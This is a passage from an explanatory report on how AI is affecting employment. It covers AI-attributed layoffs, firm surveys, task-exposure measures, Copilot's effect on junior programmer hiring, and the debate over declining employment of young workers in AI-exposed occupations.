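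In March 2026 Barrero and colleagues also asked firms how AI would affect their hiring over the next 12 months. The firms expected to hire 0.8% fewer workers with college degrees and 1.1% fewer without. These figures can't be compared directly with the 1.2% fall in headcount over three years, because they are percentages of hires rather than of all employees. If a company with 1,000 employees normally hires 300 people a year, hiring 1% fewer leaves it with three fewer employees, or 0.3% of its workforce.

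Executives reported almost no effect for 2025, while Rice and Guerrini found slower growth at adopters from late 2022 onwards. Both could be right. If an agent at the furniture shop resigns and the others keep up with the work, the owner may leave the post empty and attribute that to a tight budget, even if the chatbot made the saving possible. But the slowdown at listed companies may also have had little to do with AI.

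### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. It counted 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts to AI, more than 16 times the October figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, up 160% from the same months of 2025.

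Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Together these figures imply that AI's share of announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, while cuts for all other reasons roughly halved. Monthly totals are volatile because a few large companies can account for much of them.

Firms that attribute job cuts to AI can be in different situations. Suppose the furniture shop lays off two of its ten agents. Its chatbot may already have been settling a fifth of the disputes for months, the owner may expect it to reach that level next year, or the owner may need the agents' wages to pay for a new AI system. The count would include all three as job cuts due to AI, but software has replaced the agents' work only in the first case.

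#### Work that AI has already replaced

AI can explain a fall in headcount only if the software is doing the work before the jobs go and the firm is handling as much business as before with fewer staff hours. Companies rarely publish both their business volume and their staff hours. Klarna came fairly close, but the customer service agents its AI assistant replaced were apparently contractors. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its job cuts after staff disputed its figures.

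The surveys suggest that replacement on this scale was rare in 2025, since executives on average reported almost no effect on employment. Some firms could still have made cuts that were offset in the average by others that hired more because of AI. The evidence from freelance marketplaces is stronger, but it covers people who were never on the payroll.

#### Work that companies expect AI to replace

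Many of the recent announcements are about planned job cuts. CFi.CN reports that the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The insurer Allstate also plans to reduce staff as part of an AI efficiency programme. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that tracks job cuts, told reporters that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and linking it to long-term plans for how they work.

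A plan that runs to 2030 must rely partly on forecasts of what the technology will do. If the software performs worse than expected, the company can slow the cuts or hire again, as Klarna did. "Automation" can also mean factory and warehouse machinery that has little to do with recent AI.

Such a plan may not require many dismissals either. If 5% of a workforce resigns or retires each year and nobody replaces them, the workforce shrinks by about 19% in four years. The people affected are mostly those who would otherwise have been hired.

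#### Payroll cut to pay for AI

A firm may also cut staff to free up money for AI, whether or not AI can do their work. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), researcher Mark Ma describes how he and his colleagues analysed hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. As announcements of AI investment became more frequent, so did announcements of job cuts due to AI. Some companies began laying people off before they invested, to free up capital.

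The order of events at those companies fits the funding explanation, because a firm can't replace work with AI it hasn't bought yet. The correlation is weaker evidence, because companies mention AI far more often than they did five years ago, and that would increase both kinds of announcement even if neither caused the other.

Few ordinary firms probably need to lay people off to pay for AI. The median large US firm, with at least 500 employees, expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, which is about the cost of three or four employees. Funding is a more plausible motive for layoffs at the companies building data centres, but layoffs cover only a small part of their spending. Cutting 10,000 jobs that each cost $200,000 a year would save a technology company $2 billion a year, while the five largest investors are on course to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026.

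Some companies may also attribute layoffs to AI when the real reason is weak sales, because AI sounds better to investors. If so, this doesn't seem to work very well. Ma and colleagues found that share prices barely moved on average when companies announced AI layoffs, and in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero.

Job cuts attributed to AI may make the software less useful. In millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor, comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and firms whose employees disliked AI tended to be less productive. Ma concludes that fear of losing their jobs makes workers less willing to use AI well. That is plausible, but staff at struggling firms may dislike AI because they are unhappy with their jobs in general.

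### Employment across the economy

In their Federal Reserve review, Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the US labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed. They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the change is still ahead. They published the review in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the second half of the year.

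Economy-wide data are better at ruling out a large effect than at detecting a small one. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* looks for unusual changes across the whole labour market and finds changes comparable to those that followed earlier technologies. The researchers accept that their method could miss losses confined to a few occupations.

Layoff counts would miss any effect of AI on hiring. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Unemployed people in these occupations are taking longer to find a job, but workers are not losing their jobs at a faster rate. If two agents leave the furniture shop each year and it replaces only one, its service team shrinks without a layoff, and unemployed agents have one fewer job to apply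 for.

This fits Rice and Guerrini's finding of slower growth and the executives' plans to hire less. But this evidence is indirect because it is based on exposure, not adoption. Higher interest rates could also have reduced hiring in technology and finance, where many exposed jobs are.

Reports from businesses suggest somewhat larger effects in recent months. The Federal Reserve's October field report found job losses from AI in five of the Fed's 12 districts, according to Ehsan's *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (2026). The field report collects accounts from local businesses, so it can pick up a change early but can't measure its size. A month earlier, the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reported more reassuring results from surveys of firms in New York and northern New Jersey. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has set up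 a task force on AI, but it has not settled how widely employment will change, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026).

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and unemployment fell to 4%, according to the latest figures, released on December 4 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Jobs and unemployment can fall together because they are measured by separate surveys and because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

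The fall in jobs is very weak evidence about AI's effect on employment. Financial executives expected AI to remove 502,000 jobs in 2026, which is about 42,000 a month if the losses are spread evenly. The margin of error on a single month's change in employment is usually more than 100,000, so the November figure can't show whether a loss of that size occurred.

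## Which tasks lose demand and which gain it

A firm's headcount can stay the same while its employees' work changes a great deal. If the furniture shop's chatbot takes over the parcel questions and the ten agents spend the freed hours on disputes, the payroll still lists ten agents. Payrolls don't record tasks, so researchers need task data to see the change.

Available data suggest that demand will fall most for routine clerical work and rise for technical work and for running and checking AI. Much of the evidence on clerical work consists of forecasts. At large US companies, demand for the tasks most exposed to AI fell only slightly before 2024. In Denmark, chatbots gave many workers new tasks without measurably changing their average pay or hours.

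### What exposure scores and records of AI use can show

Four kinds of evidence are available, and each leaves out something important.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Which tasks AI could speed up | Whether anyone uses AI for them |
| Records and surveys of AI use | Which tasks people use AI for | Whether firms then need less labour |
| Job advertisements | Which skills employers ask for more or less often | What existing staff do |
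| Firms' own accounts | Which work managers think AI replaces | Whether they are right |

Exposure scores depend heavily on how researchers build them. ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) reports that earlier scores were highest for lower-paid workers in routine jobs, whereas newer ones are highest for analytical, administrative and managerial jobs. Part of that shift reflects changes in the technology. But scores also differ from usage records from the same period. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites work by Gimbel and colleagues in which many occupations rank differently on exposure than on use. In a separate analysis, Brookings found little correlation between exposure scores and use of Claude.

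Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, by Massenkoff and McCrory, reports that AI could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations but covers only 33%, a widely quoted gap. The 94% is the share of tasks that are feasible according to Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. For the 33%, Massenkoff and McCrory counted a feasible task as covered if they found enough work-related use in Claude's records. They gave full weight to use that automated the task and half weight to use that helped a person do it, then averaged across tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

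The 33% therefore depends on how much time tasks take and whether Claude does them alone or only assists. If programmers used Claude for tasks that fill 40% of their week, their score would be 40% if Claude did those tasks alone and 20% if it only assisted. The records also cover a single vendor, so a task that people do with ChatGPT looks like a task done without AI. AI may also be able to do tasks that people don't yet use it for. Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as feasible for AI, but Massenkoff and McCrory saw no one using Claude for it. Legal rules, special software or the need for human checks could explain such gaps.

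Of the recorded Claude use, 97% was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues consider feasible. Their ratings seem good at identifying work that people won't give to a language model, but much worse at predicting which of the remaining tasks they will. Eloundou and colleagues also rate 90% of office and administrative work as feasible, so the ratings do little to distinguish one office job from another.

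Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed US workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that worker's occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which they used AI for. Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their exposure predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have weaker technology skills or face stricter rules on privacy and compliance. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy used AI more than predicted.

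The survey also helps explain why records from different chatbots give conflicting results. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a contract is drafting a legal document, but software that has only the conversation to go on may classify the task as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list it as a task. Researchers who use chat records to rank occupations can therefore credit editors with work that lawyers, managers and scientists did.

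Workers doing the same task differ in whether they use AI. In two out of five tasks, more than 20% of workers use it, but Bick and colleagues found no task where more than 70% do. A firm may therefore have one employee who drafts every reply with AI and another who never does. It can't easily remove the task from the job until both work the same way.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has responded to the disagreement by merging several exposure scores and usage measures into four broad groups in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Broad groups are sensible because the sources don't support a precise ranking, but a firm or worker still can't use them to predict whether demand for a task will rise or fall.

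### What employers stop asking for

Job advertisements are a closer measure of demand. Hampole and colleagues used them to test whether firms that build AI for a task later ask for fewer of the skills that task requires.

Hampole and colleagues first identified employees whose résumés described developing AI for their employer. A language model extracted more than a million uses of AI from about 500,000 of these employees' positions, and other software compared the wording of each use with roughly 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET. They counted a use as relevant to a task if the pair was among the most similar 5% of all pairs. If 30 of a retailer's 100 AI uses are relevant to checking delivery records, that task's exposure at the firm is 30%. They then scaled exposure up for firms with more AI uses.

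Unlike most scores, this one differs between firms. JPMorgan Chase built AI for fraud detection and financial forecasting, while Walmart built it for pricing and supply chains, so an analyst's tasks could be exposed at one company and not at the other. The method finds only AI that a firm's own staff developed, so it misses AI use at the many firms that only rent it, such as a furniture shop with a chatbot subscription. The results cover listed US companies, mostly before generative AI.

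The job-advertisement test compares tasks within the same occupation, firm and year. For example, it measures whether JPMorgan Chase's advertisements for analysts dropped fraud-modelling skills faster than client-communication skills, after allowing for how demand for each was changing at other firms. A one-standard-deviation rise in a task's exposure reduced relative demand for the related skills by about 2% over five years. If fraud modelling made up 10% of the skills in a firm's analyst advertisements, such a rise would reduce its share to about 9.8%.

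Some declines were steeper. Job advertisements for claims adjusters mentioned skills in reviewing documents and investigating claims much less often, and those for industrial production managers mentioned planning and tracking operations less often.

Hampole and colleagues interpret this as AI replacing labour in the exposed tasks. That is the most natural reading, but a company that sets up a data-science team may move fraud modelling from its analysts to that team. The skill would then disappear from advertisements for analysts even though people still did the work. Employers may also stop listing skills they take for granted. And advertisements describe the people a firm wants to hire, who may do different work from its current staff.

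Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that employers in China asked less for documentation and design in job advertisements, and more for creativity and problem-solving. The declines are more informative than the increases, because a firm can add "creativity" to an advertisement without changing the job.

### Why concentrated exposure does less damage

Workers lose most when AI affects their whole job. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give the example of automatic telephone switching, which left operators with little else to do and sharply reduced demand for them.

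Suppose the furniture shop employs a chat agent and a buyer who orders sofas from manufacturers. Each works 40 hours a week, divided equally among four tasks, and produces work worth $1,000. AI reduces the value of human effort by 20% in each of the agent's four tasks. It reduces the value of the buyer's effort by 80% in order paperwork, but not in choosing models, inspecting samples or negotiating prices.

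| | Chat agent | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the four tasks | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 80%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Average exposure | 20% | 20% |
| Concentration | 0 | 0.12 |
| Value of a week's work with the same timetable | $800 | $800 |
| Value after moving hours to the best tasks | $800 | $872 |

Concentration here is the average squared distance between each task's exposure and the job's average. The agent can't gain by shifting time between tasks, because every task has lost the same amount of value. But the buyer can cut paperwork to half an hour a week and spend about 13 hours on each of the other tasks. This doesn't recover the whole loss, because the example assumes diminishing returns, with a task's value rising with the square root of the time spent on it.

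The buyer could even become more valuable than before. If faster paperwork lets the shop deal with more manufacturers, and this makes each of the other three tasks worth 20% more, the buyer's week is worth about $1,044. The shop may then want more buyers, even though AI does most of a task that used to take a quarter of their time.

### Separating AI's effect from firms' choices

A firm that can't find enough analysts may build AI to do their work, but the shortage itself may also reduce the number of analysts it employs. A firm that is doing well may both hire more people and build more AI. To separate AI's effect from such influences, Hampole and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that changes how much AI a firm adopts but should not otherwise affect its hiring.

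Their instrument relies on the fact that companies tend to keep hiring from the same universities. They predicted the share of a firm's workforce that develops AI as

**Σ (share of the firm's staff from each university, 2005–2009) × (share of that university's graduates at other firms who develop AI)**

Suppose two banks recruit from the same two universities. At the first university 2% of graduates go on to develop AI, compared with 0.5% at the second. The first bank drew 60% of its staff from the first university and the second bank drew only 20%, so their predicted shares of AI developers are 1.4% and 0.8%. The first bank can find AI staff more easily, for reasons that predate any plans it had for modern AI. To predict which tasks a firm would target, the researchers used the exposure of the same tasks at all other firms.

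Universities such as MIT and Stanford supply more than AI skills, so companies that recruit there may grow faster for reasons unrelated to AI. To check this, Hampole and colleagues removed the 50 universities that produced the most AI staff, the 50 companies that employed the most, and the high-tech industries. The estimates shrank a little but remained statistically significant. They also held up when the researchers accounted for each firm's general access to computing and engineering graduates. These checks make the instrument fairly convincing, though they can't rule out every difference between firms with different recruiting habits.

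Hampole and colleagues' main estimates, which rely on this instrument, are a 14.5% loss from average exposure and a 7.5% gain from concentration over five years. High average exposure and high concentration often occur together, and an occupation one standard deviation higher on both would lose roughly 7%.

The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. Without the instrument, average exposure reduced employment by 5.7% to 8.7%, while concentration increased it by only 1.3% to 1.9%. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference from the estimates with the instrument to errors in measuring exposure, which the instrument reduces. This is plausible because concentration is especially hard to measure at firms with only a few AI uses. But if the simpler estimates are more accurate, moving to other tasks offsets much less of the loss.

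### The net effect on employment

Firms that built more AI also grew faster, which can offset a lot of displacement. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption raised a firm's sales growth over five years by 9.7 percentage points and its employment growth by 6.8 points.

Hampole and colleagues found that the combined effect of average exposure, concentration and firm growth was small for most occupations. Average exposure alone reduced the best-paid occupations' share of employment by about 7% over five years, but once the offsetting effects of concentration and firm growth were included, their share rose by about 3%. Across the middle 60% of the pay range, the net effect was close to zero.

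| Occupation group | Net effect on employment over five years, relative to average |
|---|---|
| Legal | +7.6% |
| Architecture and engineering | −1.3% |
| Business and financial | −2.2% |
| Food preparation and serving | −4.6% |

Demand for cooks and waiters fell relative to other occupations, even though AI took over hardly any of their tasks. Their employers rarely built AI and grew more slowly than the companies that did. Relative demand for lawyers rose because the AI of that period did little legal work and many of their employers were growing. Language models can now draft and summarise legal documents, so that rise is a poor guide to future demand for lawyers.

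The method measures only how occupations fared relative to one another, so these effects add up to zero by design and can't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. Firms that adopted AI may also have grown partly by taking business from competitors.

### Which work executives expect to shrink

Baslandze and colleagues asked financial executives to divide their workforce into routine clerical, skilled technical, creative or managerial, and other roles, for 2025 and for the years ahead. On average, the executives expected the clerical share to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028. They expected a fall of more than 2.5 points in finance and in both high-skill and low-skill services, and a smaller one in manufacturing and construction.

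A fall of two percentage points can be a large change for clerks. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees do clerical work and that share falls to 18% while total employment stays the same, the company employs 20 fewer clerks, a tenth of its clerks. But the share would also fall to 18% if the company kept every clerk and hired 111 engineers.

Executives expected growth in technical roles to offset part of the loss in clerical roles, though mostly at different firms. Large firms planned the biggest clerical cuts, and small firms expected the biggest increases in technical staff. A clerk who leaves a large insurer may therefore have to learn new skills and find a new employer.

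Baslandze and colleagues also asked which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance, then divided mentions of replacement by mentions of enhancement.

| Occupation group | "Replaced" mentions per "enhanced" mention |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 2.0 |
| Business and financial | 0.83 |
| Computing | 0.60 |
| Legal | 0.47 |
| Production | 0.31 |
| Sales | 0.30 |
| Management | 0.14 |
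| Architecture and engineering | 0.10 |

Office support is the only group for which firms mentioned replacement more often than enhancement. The low ratio for management is somewhat suspect because the respondents were managers. The ratios count mentions, not jobs, so a mention covering one clerk counts as much as one covering a department of 500. When a firm mentioned both replacement and enhancement for an occupation, the researchers counted only the replacement, which raises the ratios.

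The executives' answers seem to reflect their hiring plans. A firm's expected employment growth in 2026 was 0.43 percentage points lower for each additional occupation its executive expected AI to replace. But each executive gave both figures, so this shows that their answers were consistent without testing whether their predictions were right.

### New tasks without new pay in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links workers' survey answers about AI to official records of their earnings and hours. The survey, conducted in late 2024, covered 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots.

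About 8% of chatbot users whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots reported entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with about 17% of those whose employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot or offered training. Roughly 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as drafting marketing copy with a chatbot. Another 35% involved reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as by writing rules for its use.

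Some of this work doesn't make a workplace more productive. Many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI, which increases the demand for their time but doesn't teach students anything. A tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot themselves also reported extra work because of AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings and hours since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and found no effect of chatbot use two years later. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%, and found no effect among daily users or people with new AI tasks either. Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues, by about 9% where the employer encouraged use and 4% where it didn't, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and dismissed people at about the same rates as other workplaces.

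About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. The savings were also small, averaging 3%, or about an hour in a 37-hour week, in the first version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). If employers had cut users' paid hours by the full 3%, the researchers would probably have detected it, but they could easily have missed a cut of 1%.

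An average effect of zero can also hide gains for some workers and losses for others. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, argue that changes in the tasks within a job have large and very unequal effects on earnings. The Danish study found no significant effect on pay in any of the 11 occupations, but its estimates for single occupations are much less precise than its estimate of the average effect.

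Chatbot users were, however, more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People who change occupation often do so for better pay, so AI may explain little of this growth. Newcomers may also use chatbots because they are still learning the job.

The study's records end in December 2024, before AI agents could carry out long office tasks on their own. The study is good evidence that chatbots changed work before they changed pay, but poor evidence about what agents are doing in late 2026.

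### Where forecasts and outcomes differ

Forecasts and measured changes differ most for clerical work. US executives expect it to decline substantially by 2028, yet they reported almost no effect of AI on total employment in 2025. In Denmark, AI users were moving into office jobs, and office clerks' earnings had not clearly changed. American clerks use AI less than their exposure would suggest.

The forecasts could still be right, because clerks' low use of chatbots is weak evidence that their jobs are safe. Surveys of workers can miss automation that no worker takes part in. If a firm connects AI to its invoicing system to enter invoices automatically, no clerk will report using AI for data entry. AI already covers 67% of data-entry keyers' work in Massenkoff and McCrory's usage records, which include programs that call Claude directly.

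For engineers, the disagreement is reversed. Executives mentioned AI enhancing architects' and engineers' work ten times as often as replacing it, but Hampole and colleagues estimate that AI reduced relative demand for these occupations between 2014 and 2023. The evidence on programmers is also mixed. Executives mostly described AI as enhancing computing jobs, while Anthropic ranks programmers as the most exposed occupation, with 75% of their work covered. Both can be true if firms order much more software when it becomes cheaper.

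Executives' forecasts for tasks are easier to check than most predictions about AI, because Baslandze and colleagues recorded each firm's clerical and technical shares for 2025. They could ask the same firms for the actual shares in 2028. They would also need the number of clerks, because a firm's clerical share can fall either when it loses clerical jobs or when it hires faster for other roles.

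## Why entry-level and experienced workers fare differently

AI can also affect beginners differently from experienced people in the same occupation. One AI assistant raised the output of new customer-service agents much more than that of veterans. Yet large firms that bought an AI assistant for their programmers later hired fewer junior programmers. Both findings can be true because AI that makes a beginner more productive can also let an experienced worker do without a beginner's help.

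The evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring is fairly good for programmers at large firms. It is weaker for young workers in general, because hiring in the jobs most exposed to AI began to slow before most firms had adopted it.

### How AI can help beginners and still cost them jobs

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. In the paper's 2024 draft, the gain for less skilled and less experienced agents was 30%. Assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.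 The figures of 14% on average and 34% for novices, which are still cited, come from the 2023 draft.

The assistant seems to have passed on what the best agents already knew, since weaker agents began to write more like strong ones. Weaker agents may also rely on AI more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a customer-service experiment at Alibaba, the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the strongest fifth.

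AI lowers the cost of each problem a beginner solves, so an employer could hire more beginners. But the same AI also helps experienced workers do the tasks they used to hand to beginners. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on hiring, so they couldn't test whether employers hired more beginners.

Suppose a software firm pays junior programmers $40 an hour and senior ones $80. Each week, a project takes 80 hours of junior coding plus 10 hours of a senior programmer explaining and reviewing the work. The senior could do everything alone in 55 hours. AI then cuts the juniors' coding time by 65% and the senior's solo time by 60%, after counting the time spent checking its output.

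| Arrangement | Junior hours | Senior hours | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors code, no AI | 80 | 10 | **$4,000** |
| Senior works alone, no AI | 0 | 55 | $4,400 |
| Junior codes with AI | 28 | 10 | $1,920 |
| Senior works alone with AI | 0 | 22 | **$1,760** |

AI helps the juniors more than the senior, but the firm no longer needs them because explaining and reviewing still take ten hours. That time accounts for a fifth of the cost of using juniors without AI and over two-fifths with it. If AI also halved that time, using juniors would again be the cheaper choice, at $1,520.

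Demand for beginners depends partly on how much supervision they need. In the customer-service study, customers asked for a supervisor less often when agents had an AI assistant, so the assistant probably reduced the need for supervision. The reduction may be smaller in programming, where new code has to fit a system that a beginner may not understand, and someone has to take responsibility if it fails. Beginners are also easy to replace if they only pass on what AI produces. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, some of the gains beginners made in experiments may have come from handing in AI output unchanged.

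### Junior programmers at firms that bought GitHub Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* includes the hiring data that the customer-service study lacked. Lindsey Raymond, who worked on both studies, and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft used employment data from Revelio Labs to follow 5,414 large firms that employ 38% of US programmers. All of them already managed their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. They could buy GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, from January 2023, and 62% had done so by mid-2025.

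Firms that bought Copilot had already been hiring faster than other firms, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of contract reviews, which are scheduled meetings where a firm and GitHub go over the firm's licences. A review is a convenient time to buy a new product because it brings together the legal, security and finance staff who have to approve it. The review dates were set before Copilot went on sale, so they shouldn't depend on how AI changed a firm's hiring plans.

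A year after their review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall came from the minority of firms that bought it because of the review, so hiring at those firms must have fallen much more. The estimated fall at those firms is 29%, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39. The 95% range runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

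Several checks support the result. Firms advertised 14% fewer technical jobs after a review, but the advertisements stayed open for as long as before, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people and weren't just struggling to find them. Reviews before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, so yearly budget decisions are an unlikely cause. Later reviews didn't reduce the hiring of accountants, whereas a general hiring freeze would have. The number of technical workers leaving didn't clearly change, nor did total technical headcount.

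The fall in hiring was concentrated among juniors in jobs with a lot of coding. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate each role's share of coding from job descriptions that predate Copilot. It ranged from 47% in software engineering to 5% in design engineering. At firms that bought Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Hiring of experienced software engineers didn't clearly change, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding. The estimates imply that adoption reduces this share to 52%.

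Firms also seem to have asked more of the experienced engineers they hired. The table shows how hires changed in the third and fourth quarters after a review. Changes in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Change after a contract review | Junior software engineers | Experienced software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Hires from outside the firm | −9% | **−13%** |
| Posts filled from inside | −10% | +12% |
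| Share with a graduate degree | −1.8 points | **+4.7 points** |
| Average years since first degree | 0.0 | **+1.3** |

These are averages across all reviewed firms, though only about a fifth of firms bought Copilot because of the review. If Copilot caused the whole change, experienced hires at those firms would have had about six more years of work experience than the previous norm of about nine, which is hard to believe. The direction of the change is plausible, but chance has probably inflated its size.

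Copilot also explains only part of the fall in technical hiring. Hiring at these firms began falling in March 2022, ten months before Copilot went on sale, and was 29% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that drop to Copilot, depending on how many adopters cut technical hiring as much as those that bought it because of a review.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

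Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for a similar pattern across all occupations. They used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at US employers each month up to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

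Earlier versions of the study gave two other commonly cited figures. The first version, using data to July 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's November 2025 version reported 16%. Both estimates adjusted for changes at each firm, but the 19% figure doesn't, so comparing 13% with 19% overstates how fast the gap grew. Without that adjustment, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

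The gap comes from reduced hiring, as in the programming study, and not from young workers leaving or losing jobs exposed to AI at a higher rate. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall similarly where people mostly use it for help.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI complements knowledge that comes from experience but substitutes for knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Beginners' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but this pattern is no longer significant once they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

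### What else could explain the gap

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the fall began too early for AI to be the main cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. For young software engineers and customer-service workers, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for large companies. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI in the following six months. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations had peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

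Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, partly agree, accepting that other causes explain at least some of the decline before 2024. When they adjust for changes at each firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, which fits the spread of AI much better than an earlier start. However, these firm-adjusted estimates later proved more sensitive to changes in data processing than the simple comparison did, so their best evidence on timing comes from their less stable estimates.

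The main rival explanation is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that exposed jobs are common in technology, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply with data from a 2020 study of how interest rates affect employment in each occupation. In that data, exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to rates than other occupations, such as those in construction, and adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changes the gap. But the measure mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Their stronger argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

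*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk of claiming unemployment insurance rose in exposed occupations from early 2022. The risk closely followed interest rates and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. This is a weak test of the payroll result, because people who never got a first job often can't claim. The paper's stronger evidence is that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a difference that appeared before ChatGPT's release.

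Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, which took until about November 2022, and over-hiring can't easily explain the remaining drop of roughly 17 points.

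A hiring slowdown can also shrink the youngest group because its members get older. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter without any layoffs. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which does not fit well with the idea that AI mainly replaces beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed occupations by more than the ageing effect would account for. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start younger.

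Education is the most serious complication. When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 and is only marginally significant. The smaller figure is the better estimate if the pandemic left graduates less prepared for work, but if AI replaces the knowledge that degrees provide, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

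The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, at 2 points between 2022 and 2024 compared with 13 in the ADP data, although the two sources nearly match for professional, information and financial services. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which uses separate survey data, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. The ADP figures therefore show a real change in office jobs at ADP's clients, but they are a poor estimate of what has happened to young workers nationally.

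### Why some heavy users of AI hire more beginners

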